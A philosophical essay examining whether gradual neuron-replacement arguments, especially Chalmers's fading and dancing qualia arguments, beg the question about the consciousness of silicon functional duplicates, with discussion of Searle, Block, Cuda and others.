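# Do arguments that a functional duplicate would be conscious assume what they set out to prove?

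## The replacement argument and the terms it uses

A replacement argument is a thought experiment about whether consciousness depends on what the brain is made of. In the usual version, a surgeon replaces a person's neurons, one at a time, with artificial parts that do the same job. Proponents conclude that the person would stay conscious throughout. If so, a copy of a brain in silicon or another material would also have experiences, provided it preserved the right organisation.

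Suppose the patient is awake and describing the smell of coffee. The surgeon replaces one neuron with a chip that receives the same electrical and chemical signals, computes what the neuron would have done, and sends out the same signals at the same moment. The rest of her brain receives exactly what it would have received anyway, so she goes on talking. The surgeon then replaces a neighbouring neuron. The two chips can pass signals to each other directly, so they no longer need converters between them. The surgeon continues through all hundred billion or so neurons, and the supporting cells as well if those turn out to contribute, until only chips remain. Throughout, she says only what she would have said with her old brain. No single swap looks capable of ending her experience, and nothing she says suggests that it has ended, so she is still conscious when the last neuron has been replaced.

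Critics object that the argument assumes the surgeon kept everything that matters for experience, when nobody has shown what matters. If experience depends on something in neurons that chips lack, then the surgeon removed it bit by bit. The patient's unchanged speech is no evidence against this, because the chips guarantee the same speech whether or not the experience survives.

### Consciousness, function and material

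"Consciousness" here means experience. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. A person smelling coffee is conscious in this sense, and the cup presumably is not. Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience, such as the smell of coffee or the redness of red, *qualia*. People also use "consciousness" to mean wakefulness or the ability to report what one perceives. The patient has both by stipulation, so the dispute is about whether she still has experiences, such as the smell of coffee.

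The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes functionalism as the view that causal roles define mental states, whatever material (neurons, transistors) plays those roles. On this view, pain is the state that bodily damage causes and that in turn causes wincing, complaint and the wish for it to stop. Someone who accepts functionalism about experience has little need for the replacement argument. The duplicate has a state that plays the role of pain, and the role is all there is to pain, so the duplicate is in pain. But a person who doubts that duplicates would be conscious will doubt functionalism for the same reason, so a replacement argument that relied on functionalism without stating it would not persuade anyone who didn't already accept the conclusion.

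The best-known modern version, in Chalmers's (1995) *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, tries to assume less. Chalmers separates two questions about the physical basis of experience. The first is how strong the link between the two is. Experience might be nothing over and above the physical process, or a further law of nature, like the law of gravity, might tie them together. The second question is which physical properties the link involves, and he argues only about that. He defends the principle of organisational invariance: any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious system, at a fine enough level of detail, has qualitatively identical experiences. A functionalist can accept this principle, and so can a dualist, who thinks that experience is something additional to the physical process and can treat the principle as a law of nature.

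Substrate independence is the looser claim that consciousness does not require a particular material, such as living neurons. It could be true even if organisational invariance were false, though writers often treat the two as the same claim. For example, if experience depended on some pattern in the brain's electric field, several materials might be able to generate that pattern, but a chip that merely passed on the right signals might not.

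The argument also relies on a particular sense of "possible". Something is naturally possible when the actual laws of nature allow it, whether or not anyone will ever have the technology. A stone that falls upwards is naturally impossible, even though the idea involves no contradiction. Chalmers argues that it is naturally impossible for a functional duplicate of a conscious being to lack experience. He is willing to leave open that a duplicate without experience is conceivable, just as people can conceive of a world without relativity without refuting Einstein.

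### What it takes to have the same organisation

Chalmers defines a functional organisation solely by the number of components, the possible states of each component, and the rules of dependence. The rules fix how each component's next state depends on the previous states of all the components and on the inputs to the system, and how the outputs depend on the components' states. A physical system has that organisation if it divides into the right number of parts, with the right number of states each, and if those parts cause one another's changes in the way the rules specify.

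A small device makes this concrete. It has three parts, A, B and C, and each part is either on (1) or off (0). Time moves in steps, and the rules are these:

- A is on at the next step if a signal is coming in now.
- B is on at the next step if A is on now or B is on now. (Once on, it stays on.)
- C is on at the next step if A and B are both on now.
- A bell rings whenever C is on.

Here is what happens when signals arrive at step 0 and step 3, starting with every part off:

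| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C (bell) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The device stays silent at the first signal it gets and rings at every later one. An engineer could build it from brass levers, where "on" means a lever is up, and B has a catch that stops it from dropping back. Another could build it from transistors, where "on" means a high voltage. The same rules and table describe both machines, so they are functional duplicates.

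They still differ in many ways. The brass one is heavier, and the electronic one carries currents that might move a sensitive compass beside it. The rules determine when the bell rings but not what the compass does. An advocate of organisational invariance says experience is like the bell in this respect, because under the actual laws of nature the organisation is enough to guarantee the experience, but a critic asks how anyone knows this.

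To count as duplicates, two systems with the same organisation must also be in corresponding states at the time in question. If B is on in the brass machine and off in the electronic one, a signal will ring one bell and not the other, although the rules are the same. Chalmers's example is a sleeping twin, who might share his organisation but certainly does not share his experiences. The systems must also match at a fine enough grain, the level of detail at which one describes their parts. If one described a whole brain as two components, a left hemisphere and a right one, a great many systems would count as its duplicates. Chalmers asks for a grain fine enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, and thinks that in the brain the level of neurons is probably fine enough. He calls systems that meet both conditions functional isomorphs. Here, "functional duplicate" means a functional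 isomorph of a conscious being that is made of different material.

### Four claims about a duplicate

Discussions of conscious copies tend to slide between four claims:

1. A functional duplicate of a person is conceivable.
2. A functional duplicate is naturally possible.
3. A functional duplicate would be conscious.
4. A functional duplicate would have the same experiences as the original.

The first claim requires only that the description contain no contradiction. It is easy to confuse with the more contentious claim that a duplicate *without any experience* is conceivable. Chalmers finds it hard to deny that such a duplicate is at least intelligible. The more contentious claim may well be a problem for functionalists who identify experience with a functional role, but it doesn't affect the third claim, which is about what would happen under the actual laws of nature.

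Many practical-sounding objections are to the second claim. A neuron's behaviour may not be computable, in which case no chip could do what a neuron does, or the skull may not have room for the hardware. Chalmers doubts the first objection and thinks the second is irrelevant to the principle, but his main reply is that the principle is conditional and covers only systems that match the original. If silicon cannot match a brain, the principle does not apply to silicon systems. He gives the same answer to a scenario in which the patient slowly becomes paralysed as the chips go in, because that patient is no longer a duplicate. The reply is fair, but the less closely artificial materials can match a neuron, the less a reader learns from the principle about any machine that someone might build.

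The philosophical dispute is over the third and fourth claims. A person who denies the third believes in *absent qualia*, meaning that a system could have the right organisation but no experience. In the standard example, the philosopher Ned Block imagined the population of China organising itself to carry out the functions of a single brain, and found it bizarre that a group mind should result. A person who accepts the third claim but denies the fourth believes in *inverted* or otherwise altered qualia. A silicon duplicate might then see blue where the original sees red, while sorting tomatoes from plums exactly as before. The fourth claim implies the third, since a duplicate cannot share the original's experiences without having any. But establishing that the duplicate has some experience does not establish that it has the same experience as the original. Chalmers therefore offers one argument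 against absent qualia and a second, broader one that also covers altered qualia.

Considering only the finished duplicate does little to settle either claim. Block's nation seems unlikely to have a mind, but as Chalmers points out, so does a mass of a hundred billion neurons, which we know can have one. Gradual replacement is attractive because it starts with a being that nobody doubts is conscious. The sceptic must then say where in the process consciousness fades or disappears.

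### The thought experiment before Chalmers

The idea grew out of a dispute about meaning. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued against what he called strong AI, the view that running the right program is enough to have a mind. His subject was *intentionality*, the capacity of thoughts to be about things. In his example, a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols and produces sensible answers without understanding them. Searle concluded that a machine could think only if it had causal powers equal to the brain's, which he considered a trivial consequence of the fact that brains produce thought.

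Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, answered Searle in the same issue of the journal with a short replacement story. He imagined more and more of your brain cells being replaced with chips that keep each cell's inputs and outputs the same. On Searle's view, he wrote, you would in all likelihood keep speaking just as you do now, but at some stage you would stop meaning anything by it. He presented this consequence as too odd to believe. He also complained that Searle had never said what the special causal powers were, apart from being whatever it takes to have intentionality. Replacement arguments are open to the same complaint, because saying that a duplicate has the powers that matter, without identifying them, is as safe and uninformative as saying that a thinking machine needs them.

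The philosopher John Haugeland used a different thought experiment against the same target. He imagined a Chinese speaker whose neurons have a coating that stops them from firing, and a tiny demon who stimulates each neuron as if its neighbours had fired. Haugeland argued that she would still understand Chinese, although her own neurons no longer had the required powers and the demon, who had them, knew only English. Searle answered that her neurons kept their powers and merely had some help. He added that a simulation that reproduces the brain's causes at a low enough level, rather than merely describing them, will also reproduce the effects. This is a large concession, because it allows that some replacement parts would preserve a mind, but he doesn't specify how low the level must be. Steven Savitt returned to the demon in a further commentary, which the journal printed in 1982 (though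 Chalmers lists it under 1980). Its title links the demon to the "brain simulator", a program that copies the firing of a Chinese speaker's neurons.

In *Against Neural Chauvinism*, Cuda (1985) developed the story into a full-length argument against Searle and anyone else who thinks that a mind needs neurons. In a series of operations, tiny people called homunculi take over from the neurons of a patient named Fred. At a late stage, most of the homunculi no longer touch any neurons. Each listens to the others to keep track of the state its neuron would have been in, and calls out that state. The remaining homunculi also read and adjust the neurons that carry signals into and out of Fred's "brain". Small steps have thus turned an ordinary brain into a miniature version of Block's nation, the kind of system that sceptics find absurd.

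Cuda then raises the obvious objection that after some operation, the *m*th, what remains is no longer Fred but an unconscious robot. A critic who says this has to explain what the *m*th operation did that the one before it did not. If the critic says instead that Fred's consciousness faded over many operations, they have to describe what Fred's life was like in the middle.

"Neural chauvinist" may not be a good name for Searle. In Scientific American (1990), he allowed that, for all we know, it might be possible to build a thinking machine out of silicon chips or vacuum tubes. He denied only that running a program would be enough to make it think. So he can reply to Pylyshyn and Cuda that everything depends on whether the replacements have the right causal powers, which the story does not settle.

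The roboticist Hans Moravec told a similar story in his book *Mind Children* (1988). A robot surgeon works down through a patient's brain, replacing each layer of tissue with a computer simulation, until the patient's mind is running on the machine. Moravec wanted to show, against people who tie personal identity to the body, that a person could survive the transfer. Whether the person survives is a separate question from whether the duplicate is conscious, because a conscious duplicate might still be someone else.

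Chalmers used a scenario that he called relatively familiar to argue for a stronger conclusion than Pylyshyn's. Pylyshyn needed only to show that Searle's view has a consequence readers would find hard to accept, whereas Chalmers wanted to support a general law that covers every functional duplicate and concerns experience rather than meaning. He therefore added a premise about how wrong a rational and attentive person can be about their own experience.

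## Three ways the argument might be empty

Before Chalmers added his premise about how well people know their own experience, the replacement argument was a claim about which properties the surgeon preserves. Two labels make that claim easier to examine. Let R be whatever set of properties consciousness in fact depends on, whether or not anyone knows what they are. Let F be the set of properties that the duplicate shares with the original by stipulation. In Chalmers's version, F is fine-grained functional organisation, together with being in corresponding states. The argument then runs:

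1. Anything that shares all of R with a conscious being is conscious.
2. The duplicate shares all of F with a conscious being.
3. Every property in R is also in F.
4. So the duplicate is conscious.

The reasoning is valid. If the duplicate has everything in F, and F includes everything in R, then the duplicate has everything in R, which is enough for consciousness. Line 1 is true by the definition of R. If someone found a system that shared R with a waking person but had no experience, that would show that consciousness depends on something else, which should have been included in R. Line 2 is also true by definition, because it only describes what a duplicate is. A sceptic can accept both lines without conceding anything about silicon, because only line 3, the bridge premise, makes a substantive claim.

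Whether the bridge premise is true depends on what R contains, which is disputed. If consciousness depends only on the pattern of signals among neurons, then chips that copy the signals preserve it, and the premise is true. Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff have proposed that consciousness comes from quantum computations in microtubules, tiny supporting structures inside neurons. If they are right, chips that copied only the signals would leave those computations out, and the premise would be false. It would also be false if consciousness were a certain organisation *of neural tissue*, so that the same organisation in silicon would be something else. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, compares this view to the chemistry of water. Water is H2O, so a different liquid would not be water even if it were clear and drinkable.

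A critic can object to the bridge premise without believing any of these theories, because nobody has ruled them out. Critics who call the argument empty may be making one of three complaints, which need different answers: that the bridge premise is a tautology (true purely because of what its words mean), that it begs the question, or that the argument is about duplicates that could never exist.

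### "Everything relevant"

A proponent can make the bridge premise certain by saying that the duplicate preserves *everything relevant to consciousness*. F is then just R under another name, so every property in R is in F. But then nobody can tell whether line 2 is true of any silicon system, because checking would require knowing what is relevant to consciousness, which is what the argument was supposed to help with. The proponent has moved the uncertainty from line 3 to line 2, and the argument shows only that a system with whatever it takes to be conscious is conscious. Searle could accept that conclusion, and so could someone who thinks that only mammals have experiences.

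The word "enough" can hide the same move. In an online discussion about emulating brains on computers, one commenter pointed out that uploading a brain does not guarantee that the computer runs the same algorithm as the brain. Another replied that a detailed enough emulation is guaranteed to, because that is what "enough" means. This tautology is harmless because it only specifies which emulations the commenter meant. The second commenter insisted that whether even a good emulation would be conscious was a further question. Someone who skipped that question might say that a detailed enough emulation must be conscious, since otherwise it wouldn't be detailed enough. No result could count against this claim, because however detailed an emulation without experience was, the speaker could say that it needed more detail.

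Organisational invariance also contains the phrase "fine enough", but Chalmers defines the required grain only by how the system is disposed to behave, without mentioning experience. An engineer could in principle test whether a chip meets this standard by comparing its outputs with a neuron's, without needing a theory of consciousness. Because the standard doesn't mention experience, the principle could turn out to be false. If Penrose and Hameroff were right, two systems might have the same behavioural dispositions and differ in their experiences.

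Chalmers's principle is not a tautology, since he allows that a duplicate without experience is conceivable. But even if it were contradictory for a patient's experience to fade while their reports stayed the same, Chalmers points out that this would establish only the conditional claim that *if* one system with a given organisation has certain experiences, then every system with that organisation has them. We would still need the premise that some system with a brain's organisation is conscious, and we could not learn this from logic alone. Analytic functionalism would supply this premise, because it holds that words like "pain" simply mean a functional role. But Chalmers says that it would be circular to rely on that view in an argument meant to establish it.

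### When a premise begs the question

The charge of tautology fails, then, against anyone who says what F is without mentioning consciousness. Such a person may still have no right to the bridge premise. Critics sometimes express this by saying that the conclusion is already contained in the premises, but that cannot be the fault, because it is true of every valid argument. Consider this one:

- It is raining.
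- If it is raining, the street is wet.
- So the street is wet.

The premises "It is raining" and "If it is raining, the street is wet" are together equivalent to "It is raining and the street is wet", which contains the conclusion. Ebert (2019), in *Question-Begging Arguments as Ones That Do Not Extend Knowledge*, shows that the premises of any valid argument in propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if") can be rewritten this way, with the conclusion as one of the parts. He notes that some philosophers, including Sextus Empiricus and John Stuart Mill, concluded that all valid arguments beg the question. If they were right, the charge would be worthless, because it would also apply to the critics' own arguments. But the argument about the rain can be useful, since a person indoors who hears rain on the roof can learn from it that the street is wet without looking outside.

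For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* classes begging the question as an epistemic fault rather than a logical one. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the argument cannot help anyone to know it. The encyclopedia describes a test from Harvey Siegel and John Biro, who say that people must be able to know the premises independently of the conclusion. An example about former pupils of Eton College fails the test:

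- All members of the committee are old Etonians.
- Fortesque is a member of the committee.
- So Fortesque is an old Etonian.

Suppose someone argues that Fortesque went to Eton because he is on the committee and all its members went there. You can learn something new about Fortesque from this argument if you know the general claim from a by-law that admits only old Etonians, but not if you had to check where each member went to school.

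The bridge premise is in a similar position. Anyone who could establish it by checking that every kind of system with a brain's organisation, including the silicon ones, is conscious would already know the conclusion. The proponent needs something like the by-law, which here means a reason to think that consciousness depends only on organisation. A person must be able to have that reason before deciding whether silicon systems can be conscious.

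Edwards (1998) accepts that all good arguments are circular in a weak sense, but says that an argument begs the question when it relies on an assumption that its audience cannot accept without further argument. On this account, the same argument can beg the question for one audience and not for another. Functionalists already accept the bridge premise, but proponents aim the replacement argument at people like Searle, who do not. However, a stubborn listener could reject a premise despite excellent evidence for it, and that would not make the argument bad. It seems better to ask whether someone who doubts the conclusion has an independent reason to accept the premise, even if they don't accept it.

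Ebert's own criterion fits the case less well. He imagines an idealised person who never fails to draw the simplest inferences, and says that an argument begs the question if it couldn't extend this person's knowledge. In the first version of his account, every argument with the same form as the one about the rain begs the question, because the idealised person draws that inference automatically. The criterion therefore partly measures how hard an inference is to follow, but critics of the replacement argument don't object that the four lines above are too easy.

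The independent reason doesn't have to be conclusive, either. The philosopher David Sanford, quoted in a Lander University guide to fallacies, says that the main purpose of an argument is to increase our reasonable confidence in its conclusion. Chalmers claims no more than this for his thought experiments, which he calls a plausibility argument rather than a proof. To escape the charge, he needs a premise that gives sceptics some reason to be more confident in the bridge premise.

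### Where some proponents get the bridge premise

Some replacement arguments lack such a reason. *A Logical Proof for the Emergence and Substrate Independence of Sentience*, a post on the forum LessWrong, begins with a person who remarks how strange it feels to see and to think. The remark is about her experience, so her experience must have helped to cause it. But her neurons also cause her speech by firing, and any parts that fired in the same pattern would produce the same words. She would therefore still make the remark if every neuron, and eventually the whole brain, were replaced with hardware that sent the same signals to the motor neurons. The post concludes that since experience influences behaviour, and only firing patterns drive behaviour, experience must arise from the firing patterns, whatever produces them.

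One reader objected that the argument was circular, and quoted the step where the person goes on speaking as before. The writer answered that this step was just deterministic physics. The writer was right, because the step is only about speech, so a sceptic can accept it.

The gap comes at the end of the argument. Experience might help cause the remark because it depends on something in living neurons that also helps make them fire as they do. The duplicate's electronic circuits produce the same firing pattern by other means, so the duplicate could make the same remark without experience. To rule this out, the writer would need the bridge premise that whatever gives rise to experience in a neuron is also present in any part that fires in the same way. The post offers no independent support for that premise.

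In *What Is a Mind?*, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff imagines a gadget that replaces a chunk of your brain and, by stipulation, affects the parts responsible for behaviour, speech and thought just as the chunk would have. He asks how we could be sure that you would go on speaking and thinking the same if the gadget might have changed what you see, hear or feel. He concludes that a gadget that preserves the pattern of mental functioning must also preserve the experience, and warns that readers who aren't startled by this step have probably not understood it.

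Zuboff's question can startle a sceptic without convincing them. We are sure what you will say because the story fixes the signals that leave the gadget, and we would be equally sure if the gadget had altered your experience. The question is troubling only if a change in experience would have to change what a person thinks or says. That is a substantive claim and may well be true, but someone who suspects that experience depends on the brain's material gets no reason to believe it from the stipulation about the gadget.

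Critics can also aim the charge at the wrong step. *The Limits of Artificial Consciousness*, a student essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, directs it at Chalmers's description of the gradual swaps. The essay argues that the swaps are possible only if neurons and chips are interchangeable, and that assuming this means assuming organisational invariance on a smaller scale. But Chalmers's story requires only that the chips send the same signals as the neurons, and they might do that without helping to produce the same experiences. He begins by supposing, for the sake of argument, that the all-silicon system has no experience at all. He couldn't coherently suppose that if his description of the swaps already implied that chips preserve experience.

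The essay would be right about a proponent who showed that the signals match and then treated the parts as interchangeable in every respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia's chapter on fallacies gives a similar example, in which someone argues that capital punishment is wrong because it is murder. Everyone agrees that murder is wrong, but people disagree about whether capital punishment is murder, and the arguer simply assumes that it is. Someone who calls a silicon brain "identical" or a "duplicate" can likewise assume that it is conscious without arguing for it.

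### A principle with nothing to apply to

The essay's better objection is that silicon may be unable to match a neuron even in its signals. If only living brains can have a brain's fine-grained organisation, then organisational invariance amounts to the claim that two creatures with identically structured brains, in identical states, have identical experiences. The essay calls this trivial for anyone who already thinks consciousness is physical.

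As Mogensen notes, Chalmers's conditional principle is consistent with there being no naturally possible duplicates made of anything but brain cells. If silicon duplicates are impossible, "every silicon duplicate is conscious" is only vacuously true, and so is "every silicon duplicate is unconscious". Whether this complaint succeeds depends on what a chip can do, which is a question for biology and engineering that reflection on consciousness cannot settle.

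Even if the answer were discouraging, the principle would still have some content. Chalmers points out that the molecules in a living brain change constantly while its parts keep their functional roles. The same organisation therefore occurs in slightly different material from moment to moment, and organisational invariance implies that these differences do not affect experience. A physicalist who thinks consciousness depends on the exact chemistry of a synapse could disagree. So the principle is not quite as trivial as the essay suggests, although a claim about molecules in living brains is much less exciting than one about silicon.

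The essay also infers too much from its objection to Chalmers's argument, concluding that duplicates without experience seem to be possible after all. The failure of an argument against a possibility is not evidence for it. The conclusion also conflicts with the essay's view of silicon, because if silicon cannot match a brain, no silicon duplicate is possible, conscious or unconscious.

A related worry is that a duplicate might exist without anyone being able to recognise it. How serious this is depends on what F contains. Nobody could certify that a machine shares everything relevant to consciousness without first knowing what is relevant, whereas somebody could, at least in principle, check that its parts send the signals that neurons would have sent. Chalmers's definition is therefore much easier to apply, but he has to defend the bridge premise, which would follow automatically from the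 vaguer definition.

### What preserved form leaves open

Suppose a restorer replaces the bronze in a statue of a horse with gold, one grain at a time. Each grain of gold has exactly the size, shape and position of the grain of bronze it replaces. Paint covers the statue throughout, so visitors to the gallery never notice the change. When she finishes, the horse has the same shape but contains no bronze, even though no single swap seemed capable of turning a bronze statue into a gold one.

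The shape and the bronze went through the same procedure, and only the shape survived. So we can't infer from small steps and a constant form alone whether a given property will last to the end. The shape survived because a shape is an arrangement of parts, and the restorer kept the arrangement. Music is similar. *The Limits of Artificial Consciousness* observes that someone who plays the right notes performs Bach's *Goldberg Variations*, whatever the instrument. Functionalists think consciousness is like a shape or a piece of music in this respect, while sceptics think it may be more like being made of bronze.

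We can weigh the horse statue and find that it has become more than twice as heavy. No comparable test would show whether the patient's experience has changed, since she will pass any test of what she says or does. A replacement argument therefore needs a further premise connecting experience to something that the organisation does fix. Sceptics must also have a reason to accept this premise that doesn't depend on already believing that duplicates are conscious.

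Chalmers looks for such a premise in the middle of the process. A statue that is half bronze and half gold is unremarkable, but if R contains something that F leaves out, the swaps could remove it and the patient's experience with it. Unless her experience vanished all at once, at some stage it would have faded badly while she, though rational and attentive, still described it as vivid. According to the introspection premise, such a person could not be so wrong about her own experience. The premise is not about silicon or organisation, and someone who had never thought about duplicates could find it plausible, so it is a good candidate for the by-law. Block has objected, however, that Chalmers begs the question in defending it.

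## How the fading and dancing qualia arguments work

Chalmers argues for the bridge premise without listing it among his assumptions. He supposes that it is false and tries to show that this leads to something very hard to believe. This is a *reductio ad absurdum*. The strictest kind derives a contradiction from the supposition, but Chalmers claims only to derive an implausible result, and he grants that an opponent can accept that result and keep the supposition.

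### Robot, Joe and the systems in between

The fading qualia argument compares you with Robot, a silicon system with your functional organisation. You are at a basketball game, surrounded by shouting fans and players in bright red and yellow uniforms, and you have a throbbing headache. Robot is in the same situation and behaves in the same way, but by supposition there is nothing it is like to be Robot. Between the two of you, Chalmers places a long series of systems, each with slightly more silicon than the one before. The argument then has nine steps:

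1. Robot has your organisation but no experience. (Chalmers supposes this in order to refute it.)
2. A series of small replacements leads from you to Robot, and every system in it has your organisation. (He stipulates the organisation and argues that the series is naturally possible.)
3. Somewhere in the series, rich experience either vanishes all at once or fades before it disappears. (This follows from 1 and 2.)
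4. Rich experience does not vanish all at once. (He argues for this from what laws of nature are like.)
5. So a system in the middle, called Joe, has badly faded experience. (This follows from 3 and 4.)
6. Joe judges that his experience is vivid. (He argues for this from Joe's organisation.)
7. Joe is rational and attentive. (He argues for this from Joe's organisation too.)
8. A rational, attentive, conscious being is not massively wrong about its own present experience. (He takes this, the introspection premise, from experience.)
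9. So there could be no such system as Joe, and Robot must be conscious after all.

If step 4 were false, swapping one neuron for one chip could turn a person watching a colourful game into a system with no experience at all. Any point chosen for this change, such as halfway, would be arbitrary. One could also make smaller swaps within a single neuron, until exchanging a few molecules was enough to end all experience. Chalmers argues that no known fundamental law has a sudden jump like this. In a chaotic system such as the weather, a tiny cause can have a large effect, but if we vary the cause smoothly, the effect still passes through all the values in between. If experience behaved like this, it would fade rather than vanish suddenly.

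In 1995 Chalmers added that a surgeon could make a whole field of experience blink on and off by swapping the neuron and the chip back and forth. This may be less bizarre than it sounds. Mogensen points out that some researchers take seriously the hypothesis that ordinary experience comes in separate frames with gaps between them. We would not notice the gaps, since we would have no experience during them. *The Conscious Mind* (1996) leaves out the blinking and relies on the point about laws.

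The remaining possibility is that experience fades gradually. Joe sees pale pink where you see bright red, and many shades that you can tell apart look the same to him. He hears a distant rumble instead of a roar. Chalmers is not committed to these details and allows that experience might fade in ways we cannot imagine. He needs only the claim that brightness and fine distinctions go before experience itself does, because otherwise everything would vanish at once, which would be sudden loss again. But Joe still exclaims at the bright uniforms and complains about the noise. He is wrong about almost everything he is experiencing, and he cannot discover this by paying closer attention.

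Robot would make the same false claims, but this is less troubling because, if Robot has no experience, there is in a sense nobody there to be wrong. The introspection premise applies only to conscious beings, so Chalmers needs a system in the middle of the series.

### The evidence from ordinary introspection

Two regularities from everyday life support step 8. When you judge that you are in pain, you usually are, and when you have an experience, you can usually notice it. Chalmers calls these the reliability principle and the detectability principle, and he allows exceptions to both. A distracted person may mistake a loud noise for a pain, someone may call a crimson experience maroon, and some experiences may be too brief for anyone to attend to. The premise is therefore a rule with known exceptions, and Chalmers has to show that Joe's case is not one of them.

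One candidate is blindness denial, in which patients who cannot see insist that they can. Chalmers replies that these patients' mechanisms for forming beliefs are impaired, so they might believe anything, even that they are Napoleon. Joe's beliefs, by contrast, are as coherent as yours, and he seems sensible in conversation. Chalmers infers that Joe is rational from the fact that he shares your organisation, but Block disputes this inference.

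Experience does fade when a person falls asleep, but a drowsy person also functions differently, and does not believe that they are wide awake and having intense experiences. A dog's experience of colour is presumably poorer than ours, but the dog is also worse at telling colours apart, whereas Joe can still distinguish all the wavelengths that you can. In the familiar cases, experience and functioning fade together. Joe would be the first known case in which experience faded while functioning stayed the same.

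Chalmers defends the two principles only briefly. He thinks each of us can see that they are plausible in our own case, and that it is simplest to assume they hold for others too. He also appeals to common sense, and argues that we could not begin to build a theory of consciousness if our judgements about experience were generally unreliable. This last argument is weaker than the others, because a theory could still work if those judgements were wrong in a few unusual cases.

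### Why Joe's judgements match yours

Step 6 is easy to overlook because it resembles the uncontroversial claim that Joe *says* his experience is vivid. His chips guarantee that he says this, but a system can produce words without meaning them. Chalmers considers the objection that, if his argument worked, a similar one would show that anything that behaves like a person is conscious. That would include Block's example of a giant look-up table, which stores an output for every possible pattern of inputs and only looks up the right one.

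Chalmers replies that neither the look-up table nor a perfect actor imitating you shares your judgements. They produce the same behaviour as you by quite different mechanisms, so a system partway between you and the table need not be wrong about anything. (He also doubts that small steps could turn a person into the table while preserving behaviour throughout.) Joe, by contrast, has the same internal organisation as you. The argument therefore relies on the claim that two systems with the same organisation, in corresponding states, make the same judgements.

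In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle asks you to imagine that your brain is deteriorating and you are going blind, so doctors implant silicon chips in your visual cortex. As the rest of your brain decays, they add more. In one version, your mental life continues as before. In another, you remain fully conscious but become completely paralysed. In the version relevant here, your experience shrinks while your behaviour stays the same. The doctors hold up a red object and ask what you see. You correctly judge that you are going blind and want to cry out, but you hear your own voice, which you no longer control, say that you see a red object.

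If a patient like this could have Joe's organisation, the argument would fail at step 6. His experience could fade without his being wrong about it, because he would know what was happening but be unable to tell anyone.

Chalmers answers that there is no room in the system for the new belief. The patient has supposedly come to believe that he is going blind, and he is amazed and wants to cry out. Yet his remaining neurons are doing just what they would have done while supporting his usual beliefs, and Searle would hardly want to attribute the new thoughts to the chips. The patient's mind would have gone from enjoying a basketball game to feeling trapped in a horror film, with no difference in how any part of his brain affected any other.

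This is a good reply about a patient who shares Joe's organisation, but Searle may have had a different patient in mind. He supposes that the regions responsible for consciousness decay while the chips duplicate the input-output functions of the whole central nervous system. Chips could do that without copying each neuron's role, and some part of the old brain might then have the silent thoughts. Searle wanted to show that a mind has no conceptual connection with outward behaviour, which requires only a conceivable case. He adds that he finds it "empirically absurd" to suppose that silicon could duplicate everything that neurons do. Chalmers, by contrast, asks what would happen under the laws of nature to a patient whose organisation did not change.

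A sceptic could still say that the silent patient is possible even if the chips copy every neuron's role. Part of the patient's brain is silicon, and the new belief could depend on that physical difference. Chalmers therefore needs more than the assumption that beliefs depend on something physical. He argues that a rule tying beliefs to the brain's material would be capricious, because the same organisation would amount to delight at the pretty colours when built from neurons and to despair when built partly from silicon.

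This seems right, at least for belief. Someone who believes they are going blind will normally plan, reason and direct their attention differently. The silent patient's belief would have none of these effects, even inside his head, so it is hard to see what would make it a belief. A person can accept this without deciding whether silicon systems have experiences, so Chalmers has an independent reason for step 6.

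### Prosthetic neurons and heaps of sand

Step 2 requires the mixed systems in the series to be naturally possible. Otherwise, the argument leads to an oddity that could never arise. Chalmers notes that we already have prosthetic arms and legs and sees no reason in principle why there could not be prosthetic neurons. The comparison gives limited support, because a prosthetic arm does not copy an arm cell by cell.

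A more careful objector might grant that an all-neuron brain and an all-silicon one are both possible, but deny that the two materials can work side by side. A chip next to living neurons would have to store the chemicals it releases to them, and there may be no space for a reservoir. Chalmers replies that the systems need to match for only a few seconds, so a very small reservoir would be enough, and that we could also imagine enlarging the whole system. Even if neurons and silicon could never be mixed, some pairs of materials presumably could. The objector would then have to say either that organisational invariance holds only for those materials, which looks arbitrary, or that the argument has a deeper flaw.

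Other critics compare the series to the paradox of the heap. If you take one grain from a heap of sand, you still have a heap. Repeating this step seems to prove that a single grain is a heap. The simplest version of the replacement argument has this form, since it relies on the premise that no single swap could end the patient's experience.

Chalmers's version does not rely on that thought. Chalmers allows, for the sake of argument, that experience could fade to nothing by small steps, in which case the last faint glimmer might well go with a single neuron. He rules out only a leap from rich experience to none. He rejects the gradual route because it passes through Joe, whose error would be just as strange if he were the only system between you and Robot. (Mogensen thinks that vagueness still offers a way out, if it is unclear whether Joe is conscious at all.)

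### Dancing qualia

The fading qualia argument does not rule out a silicon duplicate that sees blue where you see red. The systems between you and this duplicate might see various purples without being badly wrong about their experiences. They would be right that their colour experiences were vivid, and right about which shades looked different to them. To rule out this duplicate, Chalmers needs another kind of error, so he imagines one person's experience changing from red to blue while they are watching.

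Chalmers supposes that you have a duplicate who sees blue where you see red, and considers the systems between the two of you, in which chips make up 10 per cent of the brain, 20 per cent, and so on. Ten steps lead from red to blue, and at least one must involve a difference that a person would notice if they had both experiences. Suppose that red and blue are 100 units apart on some scale of felt difference, and that people cannot notice differences of less than 5 units. Ten unnoticeable steps would cover less than 50 units, so they would be too small to reach blue from red.

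There must therefore be two neighbouring systems that differ in at most a tenth of their material but have noticeably different experiences. Chalmers calls them himself and Bill; here they are you and Bill, and Bill's experience is blue. The first system might already contain some chips, but this would not affect the argument. The only physical difference between you is that Bill has a silicon circuit where you have a neural one.

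A surgeon now installs a circuit like Bill's in your head as a backup. It receives the same inputs as your neural circuit, so the two are always in corresponding states, but only one of them can affect the rest of your brain at a time. A switch determines which. You are looking at a red apple on your desk, and the following happens:

| Switch | Circuit in use | What you experience | What you judge |
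|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | Your own neurons | Red | Nothing has changed |
| Silicon | The copy of Bill's chips | Blue | Nothing has changed |
| Neural | Your own neurons | Red | Nothing has changed |

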